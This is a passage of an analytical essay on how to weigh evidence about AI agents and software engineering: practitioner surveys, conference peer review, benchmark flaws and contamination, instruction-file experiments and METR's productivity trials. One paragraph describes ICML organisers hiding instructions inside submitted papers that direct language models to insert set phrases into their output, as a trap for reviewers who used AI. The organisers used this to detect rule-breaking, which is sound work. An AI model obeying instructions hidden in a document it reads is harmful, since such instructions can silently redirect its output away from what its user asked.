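The strongest reason to distrust practitioners' writing is that people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird tested this at Microsoft in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016). They invited about 2,500 programmers, testers, program managers and supervisors to rate their agreement with 16 claims about software quality, most of them from research. The 564 who replied, about 22%, also ranked the sources of the opinions they held most strongly.

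Personal experience came first by a wide margin, followed by colleagues, then mentors and managers, then trade magazines. Research papers came fifth of six, ahead only of "other".

The authors then used project records to check one disputed claim, that teams spread across different places produce code as free of defects as teams in one place. They chose two projects, an operating system and a web service, each with around 8,000 programmers in more than 100 buildings. People working on the operating system tended to reject the claim, while those on the web service tended to accept it.

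Devanbu and colleagues examined roughly 400,000 files in each project. For each file, they counted the changes that fixed bugs and recorded whether at least three-quarters of all changes came from one building, city, region or country. After they accounted for the file's size, the number of changes, the number of people who had worked on it, and how far one person dominated the work, location made almost no difference in either project. Files from a single building had very slightly fewer bug fixes and files from a single region or country had very slightly more, but even the largest effect was less than a fifth of the usual threshold for a "small" one.

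The web service team's belief therefore matched its records, but the operating system team's did not. An earlier Microsoft study suggests how such a mistake can arise. Software components built mainly outside a single building had 15% more defects, but the difference disappeared when the investigators allowed for the number of people involved. A programmer could correctly notice more bugs in work spread across several sites and blame distance, when the real reason was that more people had worked on it. Confounding can mislead a doctor about a drug in the same way.

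The study is good evidence that programmers can misjudge cause and effect in their own projects. It is weaker evidence against practitioner reports in general, because respondents rated broad claims and did not describe particular events. The programmers who wrongly blamed distance could still have described a failed release accurately. Respondents were also right about some causes. The claim they agreed with most, that code review reduces defects, is among the best-supported findings in the field.

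### Whose beliefs failed the later tests?

In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, Shrikanth and Menzies (2020) later tested ten beliefs about which code tends to contain bugs against data from 37 open-source projects. Only two had strong support across the projects. One was that files are more bug-prone when their main owner contributed fewer of the lines, which just 30% of practitioners had agreed with in an earlier survey. The most popular belief, that files with a complicated history of changes tend to be buggy, had weaker support, though 76% had agreed with it.

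Most of the beliefs were true of some releases of a project but not of later ones. Shrikanth and Menzies suggest that programmers may believe things that were true of their earlier work but no longer apply. Their measure of bugs was rough, because they counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained any of a long list of words, including "minor" and "better". Even so, effects that come and go between releases are a reason for caution about any source, including a paper, that reports on a single version of a system.

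A second study, *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021), tested five older beliefs on records of 1,356 programmers who each completed ten exercises in a training course. Only the belief that quality and productivity go together had clear support. The exercises dated from 1995 to 2006 and were short, so they may be weak evidence about large projects.

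Despite their titles, both studies included beliefs that had not started with practitioners. The ten beliefs about bugs were hypotheses from research papers, and the earlier survey had asked 395 practitioners about them. The five older beliefs came from a textbook of the field's "laws" and theories. One was that a novice needs 5,000 hours to become an expert, and the paper that proposed it had more than 4,000 citations. The results count against published claims as well as the people who believed them, so they do not show that papers are more reliable than practitioners.

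### The same engineer in an interview and on a blog

Software engineering researchers have long gathered evidence from practitioners through interviews, surveys and observation. Rainer and Williams note that an engineer can reflect on an experience and write a blog post about it, or describe the same experience to a researcher, who publishes it in a study. A review that accepts only papers will count the engineer's account only if a researcher published it.

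This could easily happen with AI agents. If the insurance agent's operators had described its mistakes on their company's blog instead of telling Pan and colleagues about them, a conventional systematic review would have excluded their account.

Researchers who interview people can choose whom to approach, ask about failures, compare several companies and promise anonymity, which may make people more willing to admit mistakes. A blogger decides what to write about, often with an employer's reputation in mind. Interviews may therefore suffer less from selection effects, which may give them a higher likelihood ratio. But an engineer writing a post can check the logs, include code and data, and correct errors that readers find, while someone in an interview may be relying on memory.

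Ignoring the post means treating it as having a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which is hard to justify if the same statement counts as evidence in an interview. Peer review of the interview study does not resolve this, because although referees can ask how the researcher chose the engineers and analysed their answers, they usually cannot check whether the engineers' statements about the system were true.

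## What peer review checks in AI research, and what it misses

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review whole papers much as journals do in other fields. Three of the largest are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS publishes detailed instructions for reviewers, so readers can follow the process from submission to decision.

### What reviewers read and what they can rerun

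Authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text. Appendices follow the references, and code can go in a separate file. Reviewers mark the papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign them a batch. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) gave reviewers about five weeks, from 29 May to 2 July, to write all their reviews. Each review lists strengths, weaknesses and questions, and scores the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality. The authors replied in late July, and discussion continued until mid-August. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, then decided with a more senior colleague whether to accept the paper, and authors heard the result on 18 September.

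Reviewers don't have to read the appendices, which in agent papers often contain the prompts and the details of the set-up. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the description of a 3 includes the words "Math/other details were not carefully checked." Under these rules, a committee can accept a paper even if no reviewer checked the details.

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. Authors whose code will not run elsewhere must explain why, and acceptable reasons include specialised hardware and commercial software. The conference does not vet the code, so it advises reviewers to run it only in an isolated environment. A reviewer might rerun a small experiment this way, but repeating thousands of agent runs would take far more time and money than most volunteer reviewers have. If the agent uses a closed model,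 available only as a service, the reviewer also depends on the developer still offering the same version.

Reviewers cannot check some of the evidence behind a paper. They can ask for prompts that the authors left out, but the authors can refuse. When a claim is based on a company's private logs, reviewers usually see only the authors' summary. Pan and colleagues kept all 20 of the teams they interviewed anonymous. Their reviewers could judge the interview questions and the coding process, in which at least three researchers separately coded the notes of each interview, but could not contact a team to check its answers.

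Reviewers must not try to find out who wrote a paper. This rule protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also hides the authors' interests. NeurIPS requires a statement of funding and competing interests in the final version, after the paper has been accepted. Readers may therefore know that the authors sell the product they tested, even though the reviewers did not.

### Two committees for the same paper

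*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees review each one separately. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes how Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale at the 2021 conference, without telling the committees that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

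| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if different reviewers had read them. In 2021, committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but not by a wide margin.

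Some of the disagreement was harmless. The organisers asked the chairs of the 203 disputed papers about the disagreement and received comments on only 99. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other had missed. Some authors also focused on answering the committee that had given them better scores, which may have added to the disagreement.

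Nobody has published a repeat of the experiment for the much larger conferences of 2025 and 2026. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by one independent researcher, and its method underestimated the disagreement in its main test against the 2021 experiment.

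### How much "accepted" should count

In the 2021 figures, one committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the other accepted and 14.9% of those that the other rejected. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 (49.4 / 14.9) as evidence that a second committee would also accept the paper. The ratio for a rejection is about 0.6 (50.6 / 85.1), so a rejection is fairly weak evidence against a paper.

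This calculation uses the second committee as the standard, although it makes as many mistakes as the first. If instead a quarter of the papers deserve acceptance, and the committees are equally accurate and their mistakes on a paper are unrelated, the results fit a committee that accepts about 65% of the deserving papers and 8.5% of the rest, a ratio of nearly 8. A ratio between 3 and 8 therefore seems reasonable for acceptance as evidence that a paper meets the conference's standards.

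The ratio is probably lower for the separate claim that the paper's main finding is true. Reviewers also judge originality and importance, so they may reject a sound but dull paper and accept an exciting one with a flaw nobody noticed. If they accepted 25% of papers with a true main finding and 15% of papers with a false one (invented figures), the ratio would be about 1.7, and acceptance would raise a reader's confidence in the finding from 50% to about 63%.

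The experiments measure disagreement about acceptance, not how often reviewers misjudge a paper's soundness. Two committees can agree that a paper is sound but disagree about whether it is interesting, and they can also agree on a decision because both missed the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would be consistent without being correct.

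More direct evidence comes from an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the experiment in its survey of earlier work. If four reviewers each had a 1 in 79 chance of noticing such a flaw, all four would miss it about 95% of the time, and acceptance would be almost no evidence that the flaw was absent. Reviewers surely catch obvious mistakes more often than that, and one experiment cannot establish a general rate.

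### More papers, and reviews written by AI

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four reviews per person.

Some of these reviewers used AI to write their reviews. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-written and found signs of AI in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR's organisers gave no percentage of their own and consider the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect". They ran two detectors, told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written, and left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

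At ICML 2026, some reviewers agreed to use no AI, while others could use it to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. To detect violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers' files for language models to include two particular phrases in their output. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced that they had rejected 497 papers because the 398 authors assigned to review in return for those submissions had broken the rules. The hidden instructions exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed to use no AI, about 1% of all reviews. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this method may catch only careless reviewers who give the whole file to a model and copy out the answer. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, which excluded the people already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they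 had used AI anyway.

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of the two rules. From the papers whose authors accepted either rule, they moved a random tenth to reviewers under the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. This suggests that permitting limited AI help made little difference to the acceptance rate. The trial compared rules, which many reviewers broke, so it can't isolate the effect of using AI. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers under the two rules found the same errors.

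### Invented references in accepted papers

Language models sometimes produce references to works that do not exist. GPTZero, another company that makes AI detectors, searched 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them, about 1%. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero was using the analysis to promote a new citation checker. GPTZero therefore had a reason to look for bad cases, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so its commercial interest matters less here than it would for an estimate of how much text AI had written.

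NeurIPS acknowledges "many cases of hallucinated citations" and tells authors that these violate its code of conduct. For ICLR 2026, the organisers used software to look up every submission's references, and at least three people then checked each paper it flagged. They rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented references but did not say how many there were.

Anyone can check a reference with a search, but the reviewers of those 51 papers either did not check the invented references or did not object to them. An invented reference does not make a paper's experiment wrong, but it would be unwise to assume that reviewers are more thorough with claims that are harder to check, such as an agent's success rate on a company's own tasks.

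### How old the data are by the time of the conference

The study of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues shows how long publication can take. It appeared as a full paper in the proceedings of ICML 2026. ICLR's website also lists it for 2026 but doesn't specify the form. It was probably a workshop presentation, since large conferences do not usually publish papers that another has published.

| Date | Stage |
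|---|---|
| April 2025 | Data collection begins |
| November 2025 | Data collection ends |
| December 2025 | Preprint appears |
| 28 January 2026 | ICML's deadline for submissions |
| 30 April 2026 | ICML announces its decisions |
| 6–11 July 2026 | Conference |

When the conference opened, the newest data were about eight months old and the oldest about fifteen. Peer review took only three of those months, from the deadline to the decision. Collecting the data took longer, and the results were available in a preprint seven months before the conference.

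Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, calculated in 2026 that a leading model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, a new model would have taken the lead four or five times between the end of the data collection and the conference, and about nine times since the first interviews. An engineering post can come out much sooner. Anthropic published its postmortem on Claude Code within two months of the first of the three changes it described.

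The delay matters more for some claims than for others. A model's success rate may be out of date within weeks, while teams' reasons for limiting what their agents can do may hold for years. Pan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they advise readers to treat their results as evidence of how teams approach the work, not as fixed percentages.

### What review adds

Review improves papers, partly because authors know what reviewers will ask. NeurIPS's handbook gives "a critical baseline that is missing" as an example of a problem that could determine whether a paper is accepted. A baseline is the simpler method or earlier system that a new one has to beat. For an agent, it might be a single call to the same model without any tools. A company can leave this comparison out of a blog post because the post doesn't go through peer review.

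Authors must also complete a checklist. In the 2021 version, they had to state whether they had described the limits of their work, provided their code and data, and shown how much their results varied when they repeated an experiment. Reporting this variation is important for agents, whose scores can change by several points from one run to the next. A "no" is usually not a reason for rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues answered "no" on code and data in the 2021 checklist for their own report because their records contained personal information.

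The two published abstracts of the study by Pan and colleagues show the kind of clarification a good reviewer might request. In the abstract on ICLR's site, the team reports surveying 306 practitioners and then gives percentages for "production agents". The abstract in ICML's proceedings gives the same percentages but mentions only the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use, the group that the main analysis covers. The later wording makes the sample harder to overestimate, though it is unknown whether a reviewer prompted the change.

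NeurIPS also publishes the reviews and discussions of accepted papers, without the reviewers' names. These are more informative than acceptance alone. They may show that a reviewer who knew the benchmark well raised a problem and the authors answered it with a new experiment, or that nobody asked about the prompts. The first record would justify a higher likelihood ratio than the second.

### Papers that no reviewer has passed

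Most papers cited about current agents are probably preprints. Conference publication takes so long that a paper on an agent released in the past few months can hardly be anything else. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike when it tells authors which earlier work they must take into account.

Reviewers may already have rejected a preprint. Readers often cannot tell, because NeurIPS asks authors not to label a public version as under review there and keeps rejected papers private unless their authors choose otherwise. Even a known rejection would be limited evidence that a paper is poor, since Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues.

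The 2021 consistency experiment's own results first appeared in a blog post by the organisers that December, and the longer report followed eighteen months later. Readers of the post already had good reason to believe its main result, because the organisers had chosen the papers at random and kept the committees apart.

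## Controlled experiments on agents

Experiments are easier to run on agents than on patients because researchers can give the same agent the same task twice, from the same starting files, and change only one thing between the runs. They have used this method to test a common belief among programmers that an instruction file helps a coding agent. METR used a randomised trial to test another, that AI tools make experienced programmers faster. The first results contradicted both beliefs, but both contradictions turned out to be narrower than they first looked.

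### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Agent developers recommend instruction files, and several have given their agents a command that generates one. More than 60,000 public projects on GitHub include such a file. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents solve more problems with an instruction file than without one.

The researchers used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from 11 popular Python projects, but none of those projects had an instruction file. They therefore collected another 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose programmers had written one. AI agents picked suitable changes from 5,694 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), wrote a description of each task, and wrote most of the tests a correct solution has to pass. The researchers then inspected every task and corrected the tests for 25 of them.

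The agents worked with no instruction file, with a file generated by the agent developer's recommended command, or, on the 138 new tasks, with the project's own file. The researchers ran Anthropic's Claude Code with one model, OpenAI's Codex with two, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with one. Each agent attempted each task once under each condition, and succeeded if its change passed all the tests.

| Tasks and file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
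|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite, generated file | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 48.3% |
| New tasks, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
| New tasks, generated file | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| New tasks, project's own file | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |

On average, generated files lowered the success rate by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, while the projects' own files raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could easily explain all three differences. Their p-values, the probabilities of differences at least this large if the files had no effect, were 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

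The only statistically significant difference was that the projects' own files did better than the generated ones, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues give the gap as 7%, which is the relative difference. Even this is modest evidence, because if four independent comparisons all had no real effect behind them, at least one would produce a p-value that low about one time in seven.

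A result that is not significant can also reflect a real effect. The data on the projects' own files are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, by a rough calculation from the p-value. That rules out a large average benefit on these tasks, but not a gain of 5 points, which many teams would be happy with.

The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the projects' own files raised it by nearly as much. The files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which adds to the cost whether or not it leads to a solution. In another experiment with GPT-5.2,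 removing the section on testing from the generated files cut the cost on the new tasks by about a fifth, with no significant change in the success rate.

Many files also contain an overview of the project, which developers recommend to help agents find their way around. Agents with a file took about as many steps as those without one to reach the code they needed to change.

The paper's main claim weakened between versions. An earlier version concluded that generated files had "a marginal negative effect on task success rates", while files written by people brought a marginal gain and were the only ones likely to be worth having. The current version claims only that instruction files do not generally improve success. It still advises against generated files, because they cost more and bring no measurable benefit. Citing the study as proof that instruction files make agents worse therefore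 goes further than the current version does.

### Speed, correctness and small samples

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* that instruction files made an agent faster. They took 124 small changes that programmers had already made to ten projects, restored the project to its state before each change, and had Codex make the change again with and without the project's instruction file. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, fell 17%. The total number of tokens, most of which the model reads, was about the same.

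Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the changes were correct. They reviewed the results of 50 tasks only to check that the agent had made a real attempt. An agent that finished sooner by skipping a necessary step could have passed that check, so the study provides evidence about speed but little about the quality of the work.

The two studies' results do not conflict on correctness, because only one study measured it. They do seem to conflict on effort, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that files led to more steps and higher costs. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference, since Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, in projects whose files covered the architecture and coding conventions. Chance may also explain some of it. For Codex with GPT-5.2, the set-up closest to that of Lulla and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues recorded an increase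 from 12.1 steps to 13.6 with the projects' own files, which is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. It remains unclear whether a good file saves an agent work on small tasks.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the question with newer models. He gave Claude Code 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent tried each task three times with no instruction file, three times with the whole file in its instructions, and three times with a set of reference pages it could open when needed, for a total of 288 scored runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. None of the differences was significant.

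The experiment included only 17 tasks. Repeating a task shows how consistently an agent handles it but reveals little about other tasks, so the number of runs makes the experiment look larger than it is. In Khatri's simulation, if a file raised the success rate by 30 points, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only 57% of the time. For a 15-point increase, the figure was 13%.

These figures give a likelihood ratio for the finding of no significant effect. With the usual significance threshold, an experiment produces that result 95% of the time when there is no effect. If the true effect were 15 points, this experiment would still produce it 87% of the time, so the finding favours "no effect" over "a 15-point effect" by only 95 to 87, or about 1.1. Against a 30-point effect, the ratio is 95 to 43, or about 2.2. Khatri estimates that a study would need 120 to 200 tasks to have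 a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

Khatri's analysis of the failures may be more useful than the success rates. He looked at runs in which the agent failed only a few tests and one extra fact might have helped it pass. In one task, the agent had to renew a login credential before it expired, but its code renewed the credential only after a request had failed. In another, it applied the relevant rule in the wrong place. An instruction file with the project's conventions would not have prevented either mistake.

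One file did seem to change how an agent worked. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about 23% less time. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment, on five tasks, and it was not statistically significant. But it is plausible, and a programmer would notice the time saved, which a success rate does not measure.

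Khatri also wrongly describes the study by Gloaguen and colleagues as a test of "Claude-family agents". Only one of its four set-ups used Claude, while two used Codex and one used Qwen Code. The mistake matters because he suggests that the earlier studies reached different results because one used Codex and the other used Claude. He argues that a task that is informative for one agent may be far too easy or too hard for the other. But both studies used Codex, and they measured different things.

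### Why Vercel's file worked

Vercel's engineering post reports a much larger effect than any of these papers. Its agents passed 53% of the tests with no documentation and 100% with an index of the documentation in the instruction file. When the agent could open the documentation but wasn't explicitly told to, the pass rate stayed at 53%, and in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. Explicitly telling the agent to open it raised the pass rate to 79%.

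Vercel deliberately tested features of Next.js 16, a new version of its framework, that were not in the models' training data. An agent cannot reliably use a function it has never seen, so access to the documentation made a large difference. Vercel disclosed this choice and advised other companies to write similar tests, because documentation matters most for features the models have not seen.

Vercel's percentages all match whole numbers out of 19, so there may have been 19 tests, with 10 passes at first and 19 with the index. A jump of that size would be very unlikely to come from chance alone. Vercel's post mentions "retries to rule out model variance" but does not explain how they were counted. If a test counted as passed when any attempt succeeded, the 100% would overstate how often the agent succeeds.

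Gloaguen and colleagues ran a similar test on their own tasks, deleting all documentation from the projects except the instruction file. Generated instruction files then improved success by 2.7% on average across the three set-ups tested, which excluded Claude Code because of its cost. Vercel also found an improvement, but a much larger one. The effect was probably smaller here because the models already knew Python well and could learn a lot from the code itself.

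So an instruction file can be useful to one team without measurably changing the average number of problems solved. It helps most when it contains something the agent needs and can't find elsewhere. If the project already has good documentation, the file mostly repeats it. A team may also value things that the tests don't measure. For example, if a project requires packages to be installed only with uv, an agent that uses another tool may still pass every test, but a programmer has to correct it afterwards. A file that prevents this saves the team time without increasing the number of problems solved. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using instruction files for such conventions.

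Vercel's post is almost no evidence that instruction files help with ordinary Python problems, because Vercel would probably have got much the same result even if they didn't. It is much stronger evidence that an index helps an agent use features it has not seen before. A team with its own private framework should probably give the post more weight than the paper, while a team working on a well-documented Python project should give the paper more weight.

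### When the tests are wrong

All three experiments that measured success counted a task as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. In 2026 OpenAI examined two widely used benchmarks and found that good work could also fail their tests.

The first was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI produced in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported re-examining 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. (They are unrelated to the 138 tasks in the instruction-file study.) At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark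 even if all the other problems were sound.

In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", although that name did not appear in the task description. An agent that solved the problem correctly but chose a different name would fail. In another, the tests checked for three fixes, but the description included only one.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. The benchmark's problems come from public projects, which AI developers use as training data. Given part of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change the project had made. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced details of solutions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

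The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, which it described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* as "a clearer signal" of advanced coding ability. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because neither group examined the tasks that the filter had passed.

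The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with the top score failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if at least 27% were broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests were weak enough to accept an incomplete fix. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Flaws in the tasks can therefore make a score too low or too high, and the total alone does not show which.

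OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. As The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* notes, a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. But OpenAI also showed that its own model had seen the answers, and its second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice. The first audit named individual problems, so others can check them. These are good reasons to believe the flaws exist, though the exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement.

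Both audits appeared as posts on a company's website and were convincing without peer review. The original SWE-bench paper was peer-reviewed at ICLR, but conference reviewers could hardly have checked every test. Finding the flaws took repeated, paid reviews of individual tasks.

Flawed tests distort a comparison less than they distort a single score. An impossible task fails with or without an instruction file, so it doesn't favour either condition, but it does make a real effect look smaller. If 16% of tasks are impossible, a 5-point gain on the others appears as a gain of about 4 points overall.

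The wording of a task can affect an agent's success more than the instruction file being tested. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions more clearly, GPT-5.2's success rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. No instruction file had nearly as large an effect. OpenAI points out that the original problems often came with long discussions between a project's maintainers and contributors, which a benchmark leaves out. A benchmark with vague descriptions may therefore underestimate an agent whose users can clarify what they want, and one with unusually complete descriptions may overestimate how well an agent handles a user's first message.

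### Do AI tools speed up experienced programmers?

METR's first trial of AI coding tools avoided some of these problems by studying real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 programmers working on mature projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task, as it did in its later trial.

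Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 2% to 39% longer. In *METR's developer productivity research*, the software blogger Bowley (2026) points out that the programmers still believed AI had made them faster.

Programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed because they do each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never find out how long the other way would have taken. Time spent waiting for a model or correcting its output may also feel shorter than time spent writing code. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the trial was strong evidence that these programmers had misjudged the tools' effect.

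The first trial covered AI tools from February to June 2025, so its result is now historical. By the time the second trial began that August, more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The second trial had 57 participants, ten of them from the first, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Trial and group | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
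|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimate for the returning programmers changed direction, although its interval still includes no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers by then, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup, mainly because many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

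A growing share of programmers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. One programmer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

The tasks that participants held back can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a saving of 55%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the totals are 40 hours by hand and 32 with AI, and the measured saving is 20%.

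Agents also made it harder to record how long each task took, because programmers often started another task while an agent worked on the first. Some participants reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example because they wrote more tests or documentation in one. In those cases, the trial compared the time needed to make two different products.

METR based its view that AI had become more helpful partly on conversations with participants, so it was using practitioners' accounts to judge the direction of the error in its own randomised trial. This was reasonable because the programmers knew which tasks they had held back, and METR's records could not include those tasks. The programmers' estimates of how much time AI saved are less reliable, as the first trial had shown.

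Their refusals are better evidence than a casual opinion, since turning down paid work means giving up income. But people may prefer to work with AI because it is less tedious, even if it takes them just as long. The refusals therefore clearly show that programmers wanted the tools, but are only moderate evidence that the tools saved time.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that METR's second trial left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", but it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. Bowley warned in a blog post against the opposite mistake of treating the 18% as a confirmed productivity gain. On this point, the blog post describes METR's findings more accurately than the review does.

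### Where random assignment stops helping

Experiments are most useful when they isolate a cause. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, only the instruction file changed between conditions, so the file explains the extra cost. An engineer who added such a file to a working project would have trouble seeing this effect, because the tasks, the model and the rest of the code would be changing too. The same method can test other choices, such as whether to use one agent or several working together.

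The answer applies only to the models tested, and developers replace models quickly. Gloaguen and colleagues used models from late 2025. Khatri got a similar result with newer models, but his sample was too small to rule out a change. Better models might make instruction files less useful because they can work out more from the code, or more useful because they follow detailed instructions more reliably. An experiment on last year's models can't show which is happening.

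The tasks are also never a random sample of what people do with agents. Gloaguen and colleagues needed problems with testable answers, Lulla and colleagues needed small ones, and Vercel wanted problems that required new documentation. Each choice suited the study's purpose but also affected its result. Before applying one of these results, it helps to compare the study's tasks with your own.

An agent will attempt a task with or without an instruction file, but people can refuse to work without AI. The more useful they think the tools are, the harder it is to recruit a comparison group. METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept the condition without AI. It has also considered giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop participants from holding tasks back but make the work less like their normal jobs. A third option it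 has considered is assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would also stop participants from holding tasks back, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

METR also planned to use questionnaires and records of programmers' work, and it ran a survey in 2026. These methods can include people who would never agree to give up AI, but they can't show how long the same work would have taken without it.

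## Surveys and interviews of people who run agents

Surveys and interviews can cover systems that outside researchers cannot experiment on, such as an insurance agent that handles confidential medical records. They work only if the people who run those systems know the answers and are willing to share them. Pan and colleagues used both methods to find out how teams build agents for real users. More than half of these researchers worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and the others included staff of IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

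### Twenty interviews and 306 survey answers

For the interviews, the researchers began with agent teams they knew at large technology companies. They then found teams in other industries and countries through talks at technical events and snowball sampling, in which one contact leads to the next. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Of the 20 systems, 14 were in full production and six were pilots with real users.

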